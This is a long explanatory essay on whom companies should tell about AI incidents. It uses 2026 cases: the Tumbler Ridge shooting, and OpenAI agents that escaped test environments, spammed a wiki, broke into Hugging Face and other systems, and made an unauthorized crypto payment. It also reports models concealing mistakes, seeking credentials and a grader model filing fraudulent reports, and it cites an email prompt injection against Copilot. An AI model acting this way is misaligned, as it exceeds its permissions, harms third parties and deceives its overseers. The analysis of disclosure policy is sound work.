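# Who should be told about AI incidents: regulators, affected people or the public

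## AI incidents and the people who can be told about them

AI incident disclosure concerns whom a company should tell, and how soon, after an AI system it built or runs has caused harm. The company could tell a regulator, the system's users, other people the system harmed, or the public. A hospital whose scan-reading software missed tumours for a month, for instance, could report the fault to a health authority, alert its doctors, write to the patients or publish an account. It could also do all four, in which case much of the dispute is about the order.

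### What counts as an AI incident

Much of the later work on AI incidents borrows its definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

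Their notes widen this considerably. Misuse counts, so a scam that uses a cloned voice is as much an incident as a crash caused by faulty driving software. Harm to a group also counts, and they define groups to include people who live in the same place or share a characteristic or an activity. A company may therefore owe an explanation to a whole town, or to all the patients of one hospital.

Definitions differ on whether events that nearly caused harm count as incidents. Perset and Aranda put these near misses in a separate class, the "AI hazard". The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, treat them as incidents. For an event to count as a near miss, Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, require that something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power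 therefore counts, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not.

Whether "incident" includes near misses affects who can be told. A near miss has no victim to notify, but a regulator or another developer can learn a lot from it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody has established that AI incidents follow the same pattern, but if they do, a rule limited to actual harm would miss most of what there is to learn. Legislators have mostly chosen narrower terms, such as "serious incident" in the EU and "critical safety incident" in California. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the laws it reviewed defines "incident" on its own.

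The developer builds the AI system, and the deployer puts it to use, as the hospital does with its scanning software. The doctor who reads the output is a user. The patient, who has never touched the software and may not know it exists, is an affected third party, meaning someone harmed by the system who is neither its user nor its customer. The form that Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) drafted for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* distinguishes users from affected third parties by letting the person who submits a report tick "user" or "affected stakeholder". Sidhu and colleagues observe that the European Commission's template focuses narrowly on users in identifying who was harmed.

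### What each recipient can do

A regulator can investigate an incident by demanding records that a company would not publish and comparing reports from several companies, and it can order a fix. With early notice, it may also be able to limit the damage. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate containment. The precedents are nuclear plants, which must notify their US regulator within 1 to 24 hours depending on severity, and laboratories, which have 24 hours after an organism escapes. But a regulator seldom knows who was harmed, and a report that stays in its files does not help those people directly.

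Users can protect themselves and sometimes other people. A doctor who hears that the software is missing tumours can stop relying on it and recheck last month's scans. The deployer, the developer's customer, is often even better placed to protect patients because it has the patient list.

Third parties affected by an incident can use the information to protect themselves or seek redress, for example by getting a second scan, having a record corrected, filing a complaint or claiming compensation. To do so, they have to know that an AI system was involved, which is not always obvious. The AI Incident Database's examples include a pedestrian killed by an autonomous car and an innocent person arrested because of a facial recognition system. Anyone can see that the car hit the pedestrian, but the arrested man has no reason to contest the software's match unless someone tells him about it.

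The public can apply pressure through journalists, researchers, investors and voters, but its effects are uneven. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database for formal acknowledgements by a developer or deployer. Since the database's editors began tagging such responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. Incidents in which a large technology company both built and ran the system drew few or no formal responses. The strongest demand for new legislation followed incidents with no identifiable developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video of real people). Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get fuller responses than individuals do, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post. Publicity can therefore influence legislators even when it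 draws little response from the company involved.

### Warning, notice and public account

Three duties tend to run together in discussions of disclosure, and the hospital example helps to pull them apart.

A warning is given before harm occurs, or at least before more occurs. When the developer of the scanning software learns that an update has made the software miss small tumours, it can tell every hospital to stop trusting the readings. It can do this before it knows the cause, since a prompt but incomplete warning is more useful than a full account a month later.

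A notice is sent after the harm to the particular people who suffered it. If software misreads patients' scans, for example, the hospital writes to those patients, tells each of them what happened in their case, and explains what they can do now. Someone needs a list of the affected patients' names to send these notices.

A public account explains to everyone, including people with nothing at stake, what failed, how many patients were affected, and what the company has changed since. It depends on finding the cause, which takes time, and it need not identify any patient.

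A company can notify the people affected by an incident, warn others at risk or publish an account of it, and it can do one of these well while neglecting the others. A press release about a fault in "some scans" doesn't tell patients whether their own scans were affected. If the company instead sends private letters to five hundred patients, a hospital in the next city that runs the same software gets no warning. A confidential report to a regulator does none of the three, although the regulator may then order any of them. A near miss may call for a warning and perhaps a public account, but there is nobody to notify because nobody was affected.

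In practice, the line between before and after an incident is less clear, because software faults repeat. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. While the faulty version is still running, the people it has already harmed and those it will harm next need much the same message.

### Why AI strains older habits of notification

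A manufacturer that recalls a toaster tries to reach the people who bought it, and a bank that loses data writes to its account holders. These practices work fairly well because the people at risk are mostly the company's customers, one company is clearly responsible, and someone can usually find out what went wrong. Each of these conditions is less likely to hold for AI incidents.

Take the people at risk. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded by hand 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Most of them harmed people who had not interacted with the system. Malicious use was a common cause, and in those cases the user is the culprit: the developer has an account for the fraudster and no address for the person he defrauded. (*Whose Risks Count?*, a 2026 study of 1,901 incidents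 and corporate disclosures, has separate codes for misuse by a deployer, a user and a third party.)

The finding does not hold for AI of every kind. Li and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents across AI in general, in which the great majority harmed the person interacting directly with the system. The two studies also used different methods. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to sort the incidents. Li and colleagues recorded only the two most severe harms from each incident and judged severity partly by how large a group was affected, which would favour harm to a community over harm to a single user. Third parties seem to make up a large share of the people harmed by generative AI, but the evidence is too weak to give a general figure.

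It can also be unclear who is responsible for telling affected people. Many deployers may build products on the same model, and Wei and Heim expect more service providers to combine models from several developers. When such a product fails, complaints may reach a deployer that doesn't understand the fault and never reach the developer that could. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, people with a faulty product had gone to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. Sidhu and colleagues add that cloud providers and partner companies may also hold parts of the evidence. They also note that developers and deployers may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, until the people affected report them. In those cases, companies can't inform victims until they have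 heard from some of them.

The remaining difficulty is proving what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or an email account. The paper argues that to find out why an agent did something harmful, an investigator needs its activity logs, documentation of the system, details of the tools it used and, where it exists, its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Public reports contain almost none of this, partly because it is sensitive. Victims may also see very little. In one of the paper's examples, security testers hid instructions in an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give up a user's private information without the user's knowledge. If criminals had done the same, the user would not have known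 there was anything to report.

Access to the records does not guarantee a quick answer either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could only suggest that several changes had combined to produce the problem, though each had looked beneficial. A company in that position can warn its users at once, but it cannot yet give the public a reliable account of what happened.

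### How the public finds out now

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from news reports, because the main databases draw on them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found only two organisations that tried to collect AI incidents of every kind, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository. Both relied on the public to send in media reports.

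The AI Incident Database began with a list of links from two researchers. A research assistant then searched Google for similar cases and read the promising results on the first three pages. Airlines in the United States must report accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration. No comparable duty existed for AI when the database started, so its founders settled for incidents notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore describes the contents as "public incidents" rather than all known ones. Today volunteers submit reports and editors decide which to admit. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to prefer a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's own disclosure if one is publicly available and readable, and otherwise to use an independent news report.

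The OECD's monitor collects AI incidents from news articles automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and other events. They sort about 1,000 events a day, of which between 10 and 30 remain after sorting (the OECD gives both figures). The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage of harms that come to light slowly is likely to end up as a separate event. The OECD is developing a channel for open submissions. It started with news reports because many other incidents "are not disclosed publicly", according to its *AI Incidents* overview.

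News coverage of AI incidents is selective and can be late. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) caution that the AI Incident Database has too few minor events and too many high-profile ones. They give a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 autonomous vehicle incidents between 2014 and 2025, which is a long time for the public to wait for a first report. A few very late reports could account for much of that average, and it does not measure when the injured people found out.

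A more basic limitation is that nearly every statistic on the subject, including those of Li and colleagues and of Richards and colleagues, is based on incidents that somebody had already made public. These statistics leave out incidents that a company noticed, fixed and mentioned to nobody, which are exactly the kind that bear on whether disclosure rules are needed.

### The four positions

Some would tell regulators first and in confidence, as under the new AI incident rules, because companies will say more to an authority that can investigate without exposing them. Others want the responsible organisation to write directly to the people affected, as companies already do after a data breach, so that they can protect themselves and claim redress. Advocates of public disclosure look to chemical right-to-know laws, which entitle people to information about nearby hazards whether or not harm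 has occurred, and they count on neighbours and the press to push companies to act. Some would withhold part of the information, much as security researchers delay publishing a software flaw until there is a fix, because a full description of how an AI system failed can show people how to make it fail again.

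## Tumbler Ridge and the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, spent much of 2026 in two disputes about whom it should have told and when. One is about a user whose account it closed without telling the police, and who killed eight people about eight months later. The other is about AI agents that got into other organisations' websites and computer systems while OpenAI was training and testing them. Some of those organisations noticed the intrusions themselves, and others heard from OpenAI weeks or months later.

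### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI employees flagged a ChatGPT account because its owner had been describing gun violence. About a dozen of them debated whether to alert the authorities and decided not to, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company banned the account but, the *Journal* reported, did not go to the police because the activity fell short of its criteria for an imminent threat.

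OpenAI has described this test publicly. Gizmodo reports that when OpenAI's software detects that a user is planning to hurt other people, the conversation goes to human reviewers, who can report the user to the police if they judge the threat to be imminent. Under such a rule, OpenAI would ordinarily ban a user who alarms the reviewers but does not seem about to act, without telling anyone.

On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and stepbrother and then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia. She then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) afterwards to help investigate. The province's privacy commissioner wrote to OpenAI in February in response to press reports linking ChatGPT with the killings, so those reports appeared within three weeks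 of the shooting. The public, including the town, learned of the ban and the staff debate from the *Journal*, by which time OpenAI had known about them for eight months.

Politicians reacted at once. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, told the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation in February that the country needed a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities about a flagged user. After a meeting that month with OpenAI's head of policy and six colleagues, Sean Fraser, the federal justice minister, said the government would make changes itself if the company did not do so very quickly.

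Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised Eby an apology. About a month later, in late April, he delivered it in a letter to a local outlet, Tumbler RidgeLines. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted law enforcement when it banned the account. He said he had waited out of respect for a community in mourning, according to CJDC-TV's *OpenAI CEO sends apology letter to Tumbler Ridge*. Eby called the apology necessary "and yet grossly insufficient". In the passages that CJDC-TV quotes, Altman does not explain what the reviewers had read or why they had decided it fell short of a threat. A spokesperson declined to add anything to the letter.

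The independent provincial privacy commissioner has had trouble getting that explanation too. In February, the commissioner's office asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and about the shooter's exchanges with its applications. The office says the company did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the information in September. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 30 October 2026) reports that the company then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order. The investigation covers how ChatGPT used personal information, including whether its responses could influence behaviour. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so the report gives only the commissioner's side.

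On 21 September the province itself sued OpenAI in California, alleging that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Survivors and witnesses of the school shooting are also suing, alleging negligence. The province alleges both that OpenAI should have called and that a call would have worked. The second allegation may be harder to prove. Eight months passed between the ban and the killings, and whether a call would have worked depends on what the police could lawfully have done in the summer of 2025 about a person who had described violence to a chatbot.

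On 24 September, *Mother Jones* published what it presented as the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, called the details shocking and worse than she had ever imagined, and demanded strict, mandatory regulation to protect children. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that the magazine does not describe its sources, and that OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the article. If the article is accurate, the ban was less effective than it seemed, because the shooter later used a second account.

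Sharma's government had sued OpenAI three days earlier, yet she seems to have learned what the conversations contained from a magazine. The police may have held the records for months while her government was still trying to get them by court order. An RCMP spokesman, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark, told The Canadian Press that investigators had used every available legal process to get relevant information from social media and digital platforms, and that every company that received a request had complied. He did not name OpenAI in that remark.

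The dispute about June 2025 is over whether OpenAI should have warned someone. Nobody had yet been harmed, so OpenAI had no victims to notify and no failure to explain in public. It could hardly have warned the people who later died, either. According to *Mother Jones*, the conversations that led to the ban concerned an attack on a famous mall, so a warning to the target would have gone to the wrong people. That left the police, but most AI incident rules call for reports to regulators.

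An incident reporting rule would probably not have changed the outcome. In June 2025 the account was at most what the OECD calls a hazard, and a duty triggered by harm would not have applied to OpenAI until the day of the shooting. Eby's proposal fits this case better because it covers flagged users and applies before anyone is hurt, but the threshold is hard to set. Requiring an imminent threat would miss dangerous people who have not begun to prepare, while a looser test would send the police after people who were writing fiction or venting their anger and needlessly expose their private conversations.

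After 10 February the other two duties also applied. The bereaved families had a claim to a notice of what OpenAI had seen and decided, and the public to an account of how the reviewing worked and what the company had changed. As far as is known, OpenAI has provided only a letter of apology addressed to the whole town. Most of the detail has come from journalists, and more may come from the lawsuits and the privacy investigation.

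### The Hugging Face breach

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents in what it intended to be closed test environments, but some of them got out. They filled a German wiki with messages, and in July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Most of the dates come from three sources. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, is the developer's own reconstruction. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the notice the victim published at the time. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) covers the wiki incident.

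| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first post on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers | Nobody, as far as anyone has reported | SiliconANGLE |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | That team | OpenAI |
| June | A DseWiki moderator spots the posts and starts deleting them | The moderator | SiliconANGLE |
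| 21 June | Addresses on OpenAI's own network visit the wiki; the posts stop the next day | Apparently someone at OpenAI | SiliconANGLE |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face over a weekend | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice | The public, but not whose agents they were | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems | OpenAI's security staff | OpenAI |
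| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | Everyone | OpenAI |
| 4 September | Outside researchers publish their report on DseWiki | The public | SiliconANGLE |

In a later statement about the Hugging Face breach, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had "disclosed publicly the very next day". That is correct if the count starts on 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators made the connection, although Hugging Face had gone public five days before OpenAI did. OpenAI's disclosure came two days after the alert on its own systems, about ten days after the break-in, and about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs in late May.

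Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, starts the timeline earlier. It writes that OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the hack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. These accounts can both be true, because the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, and Hugging Face's notice had been public for four days by the time investigators linked the alert to the breach. OpenAI's timeline does not show whether they would have made the link without the notice.

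The choice of starting point matters for any rule with a deadline. Under the EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed, the deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, and by that measure OpenAI was prompt. But a company that monitors its systems badly becomes aware late and can still meet every deadline. One OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Booth for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), said that the company did not by default monitor the system on which it ran models under evaluation.

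A rule that starts the reporting clock when a company is "aware" of an incident also needs to specify whose knowledge counts. In its August account, OpenAI says an internal team saw some of the agents' messages and some forbidden internet use in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the messages or did not grasp what they meant. If one team's knowledge counts as the company's, OpenAI's clock started weeks before the break-in. A warning inside the company might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its detection and response in that period.

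Hugging Face told people most of what it could on 16 July. It warned users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It promised to directly notify any partners or customers whose data the intruders had reached, though it was still working out whether there were any. It also published an account of the intrusion and said that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. It could not say who was responsible. It wrote that it did not know which model was driving the agents, and only OpenAI could supply that information. For five days, the police therefore had a report that did not identify the attacker, although the attack had come from a test at OpenAI.

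All three duties therefore arose in this case, and the duty to notify passed from one company to the next. OpenAI owed a notice to Hugging Face, which owed one to any customer whose private data the agents had read. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the break-in, and a few more during other tests. It said it would keep notifying the owners of those services directly. The account holders would presumably have to hear from the service owners.

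OpenAI said it published before finishing its investigation to help people who defend computer systems understand what had happened and what current models can do. That is the argument for an early warning. OpenAI published a fuller account five weeks later, on 26 August, and said then that the events had not affected its own customers' data.

No law required OpenAI to disclose the breach, according to Booth. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but Booth writes that these laws apply only where an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored his state's law, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered the breach, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. He wrote that he was glad OpenAI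 had disclosed the incident, but that the law should have required it to.

After the disclosure, fifteen states demanded that evidence about the breach be kept, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Several competing developers disclosed their own incidents in the following days and weeks.

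### The wiki that nobody wrote to

The DseWiki episode did far less damage than the breach but stayed hidden for much longer. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In the four weeks from 24 May, OpenAI's agents added roughly 17,000 posts, which they used to share answers to their tasks with each other. A moderator began deleting the posts in June, and backup pages appeared in response. The agents wrote under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", which might have given the moderator a clue to their origin, though anyone could have used that name.

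Outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them on 4 September. They counted about a thousand more posts on other sites, including PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

The date OpenAI first learned of the posts is disputed. The earliest evidence is from 21 June, when someone apparently browsed the wiki by hand from IP addresses on the company's San Francisco network. The posts stopped the next day. This evidence is circumstantial because an IP address doesn't identify the user or establish what they understood, but the timing makes coincidence unlikely. If someone at OpenAI did see the posts that day, the public found out 75 days later.

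The second piece of evidence is a Reuters report in which unnamed employees said that staff had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that report and did not say what it had known or when, but denied that its lawyers had pressured the employees. The Next Web says that Reuters described the company's leadership as hiding the episode while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, and that a spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. Both reported denials concern lawyers, but the accusation in Fortune's account concerns executives.

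OpenAI explained its silence by saying that it had put the two events in different categories. Hugging Face was a security breach with an outside victim, so the company followed the usual procedure for security incidents. It saw the wiki as another case of misalignment, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI said that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications and system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. It said that before July it had described early signs of agents misusing the internet in such publications. It added that neither it nor the rest of the industry had a standard for reporting such behaviour.

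The part about standards is partly convincing. The Next Web, which is otherwise sceptical, accepts that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the EU code's reporting categories. But the explanation covers only the public account, and the more obvious omission was a notice to the wiki. Researchers can learn from a system card that agents sometimes post where they should not, but the card doesn't help a moderator who is deleting thousands of pages and wants to know who is responsible and whether it will stop. SiliconANGLE's report mentions no message from OpenAI to the moderator. Writing to one wiki would have taken very little effort, and the company could have done it without deciding whether the episode was a security incident or a research finding.

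The wiki case also shows how harm that is trivial in total can fall on very few people. Some lost volunteer time is minor by the standards of the OECD's list of harms, and a threshold high enough to spare companies from reporting every stray post would exclude it. Yet the person who lost the time was easy to find and, if told, could have blocked the posts or complained to the company.

### OpenAI's disclosure process

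OpenAI promised a framework in early September and published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on the 16th, with reports on six cases. In these cases, models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to the public internet or communicated with one another when they should have been working separately.

Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). Larger investigations take longer, and the company expects these to be mainly complex cases involving third parties. It may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends,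 but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can hold back the details. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish a case can take it to senior leadership.

Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for disclosure and because it thought sharing what it was learning was important. He hoped the process would inform shared standards and regulation. OpenAI also says it leans towards publishing when unsure how significant a case is, and that it wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

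The firm deadlines thus apply mostly to cases that involve no outsider, and the cases that matter most to outsiders take longest. There is a good reason to delay publication: if an agent has found a weakness in somebody's website, publishing it before the owner has repaired it invites others to exploit it. But that doesn't justify delaying a private message to the owner, who needs to know about the weakness to repair it. The timetable that Fried and Sabin report sets no deadline for such a message.

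The process also gives nobody outside OpenAI a say. The company's teams judge what counts as a case and how complicated it is, and the final appeal is to senior leadership. Reuters' sources alleged that executives had wanted the wiki kept quiet. If so, an employee who objected would be appealing to the people who had made the decision. The right of appeal is still better than none, because it puts an objection on the record inside the company.

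### Notices to third parties and Transluce's findings

As well as publishing reports, OpenAI has been writing to the organisations its models affected. It had notified dozens of them by late September, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a summary of the company's own statement. OpenAI said it was sending the notices on a rolling basis. It started with cases where its models might have got past a third party's security controls, made an online service harder to use or otherwise harmed a website. One category was "agent spam", the company's term for posts by agents on other people's sites that may alter information there and need cleaning up. The DseWiki case would now belong in that category.

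OpenAI published anonymised summaries of these cases. It is sensible to send the details to the affected organisation and give the public an account without names. But this depends on the notices arriving, because an organisation that OpenAI has missed cannot recognise itself in an anonymous summary. OpenAI says its review will need significant time and resources. It is working backwards month by month from the July breach, so an organisation affected early in the year would tend to be told last.

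On 25 September the company added that it had identified 53 instances in which agents had posted images supplied by users to image-hosting sites, at links that were not publicly listed. With the hosts' help it had removed most of the content and was still removing the rest. Newsroom America's summary mentions no notice to these users. OpenAI could in principle reach them more easily than the strangers affected by the other incidents, although a company that strips names from its training data may no longer be able to tell whose image is whose.

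OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had used two websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and data from the US Census Bureau. MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents had read publicly available information. OpenAI found no sign that they had entered accounts, obtained nonpublic information or changed anything at the commission. It said most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research in which agents looked up public sources, including government websites.

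The company also cautioned that receiving a letter does not mean a security incident has occurred. A letter may simply point out a design issue or a weakness that the recipient would want to fix. The letters therefore serve partly as useful warnings, and the number of organisations notified is a poor measure of how much harm the agents did.

In a report published that Friday, Transluce, an independent research lab that evaluates AI systems, said that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The department said its own checks had found no impact on the site or its databases. Transluce also found what it called rogue activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state government sites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, but it could not clearly attribute all of it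 to OpenAI. A spokesperson said the lab had found data on the open web about some of the agents' activities and had brought it to OpenAI's attention. OpenAI said it was reviewing the report.

If Transluce is right about the Education Department, people outside OpenAI were the first to make all three of the best-known cases public. Hugging Face announced its own breach, the Nightingale Collective and Reuters exposed the wiki, and Transluce reported the attempt on the department. OpenAI might still have disclosed each case itself, as its review was under way. The cases show that outsiders can discover a good deal when agents leave traces on public websites. But outsiders cannot see what happens on a company's internal systems or a victim's private ones, so the public depends on the company or the victim to disclose it.

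### Nineteen incidents by mid-October

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by 16 October, including four added that week. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. Forlini dates the earliest to January, but Fried and Sabin had described one from October 2025 among the six published in September. All four new incidents took place in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September.

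It marked two of the four as critical. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI did not name the website and did not immediately answer when Fortune asked which it was. In the other, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's internal systems and changed them. Someone who runs a government statistics site can learn from the first entry that this happened to some site, but would need a direct notice to learn that it was theirs.

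In another of the June cases, a model being tested on 26 June made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September and published the case in mid-October, so it took between nine and fourteen weeks to notice and then between two and six weeks to tell the public. A strict publication deadline would have shortened only the second delay. In the wiki case, if the evidence about 21 June is sound, the second delay was the longer one, because people at OpenAI noticed within a month and the company said nothing for more than two months.

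OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security controls, cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. The latest incident on the company's page was on 6 October, when a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. Forlini described the incident from that page ten days later. A single case is weak evidence, but such quick disclosure is what one would expect if most of the earlier delay came from OpenAI not looking for incidents.

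## The case for telling regulators first, in confidence

For most of 2026, OpenAI decided for itself what to disclose about its agents, when, and to whom. Supporters of incident reporting laws would require the company to report incidents to a public authority within days. The authority would keep each report confidential while officials worked out who else needed to know.

### Why an authority might come first

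A company usually learns that its system has done something wrong before it learns why, or whom it has harmed. At that stage it can't notify the victims, and a public statement may turn out to be false. It can still report to a regulator and correct the report later.

An authority can also obtain material that a company would never publish. An agent's activity logs may contain users' private messages, and the technical documentation may reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use. California's legislators gave a similar reason for closing incident reports to the public. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they reason that publishing such reports could endanger people or hinder the response to the incident.

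A regulator that hears from every developer can compare cases. After OpenAI admitted in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, several competitors disclosed their own incidents within weeks. If they had all been reporting to one regulator, its staff might have noticed earlier that agents were getting out of test environments at more than one company. The staff could then have asked companies that had reported nothing whether they had looked for similar incidents.

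Regulators can also check a report before it alarms anyone. Transluce had only traces on the open web as evidence when it reported the attempt to hack the Education Department's website. A regulator could have compared OpenAI's logs with the department's before any announcement. Checking first matters most when a false alarm would itself cause harm, for example if patients stopped trusting scans that were correct.

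The argument that matters most to companies is that confidentiality encourages candour. A company that expects its first report to appear in the newspapers, and then in a lawsuit, has good reason to wait until its lawyers are sure of every sentence. If the report is confidential, the company risks less by reporting early, even if some details turn out to be wrong. Whether companies actually report more when the public can't read the reports is an empirical question.

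Some supporters of incident reporting want the information to reach the public as well as the regulator. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, urged lawmakers to supplement pre-release testing with adverse event reporting so that government and the public could "learn about the technology as it evolves". If the reports go only to a regulator, the public can learn from them only if someone passes them on.

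### Aviation's confidential reports

Defenders of confidential reporting usually cite aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

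The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a national programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their accounts to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and put the accounts in a database that anyone can search.

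People who report also get some protection. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, has no other recent violation, and was not involved in a crime or an accident. The system has received well over a million reports since 1976.

The Dulles case is good support for telling regulators first. United acted responsibly towards its own pilots, but the people who died were another airline's passengers. A third party was needed to pass the lesson from one airline to the other.

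### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report incidents to the state in confidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

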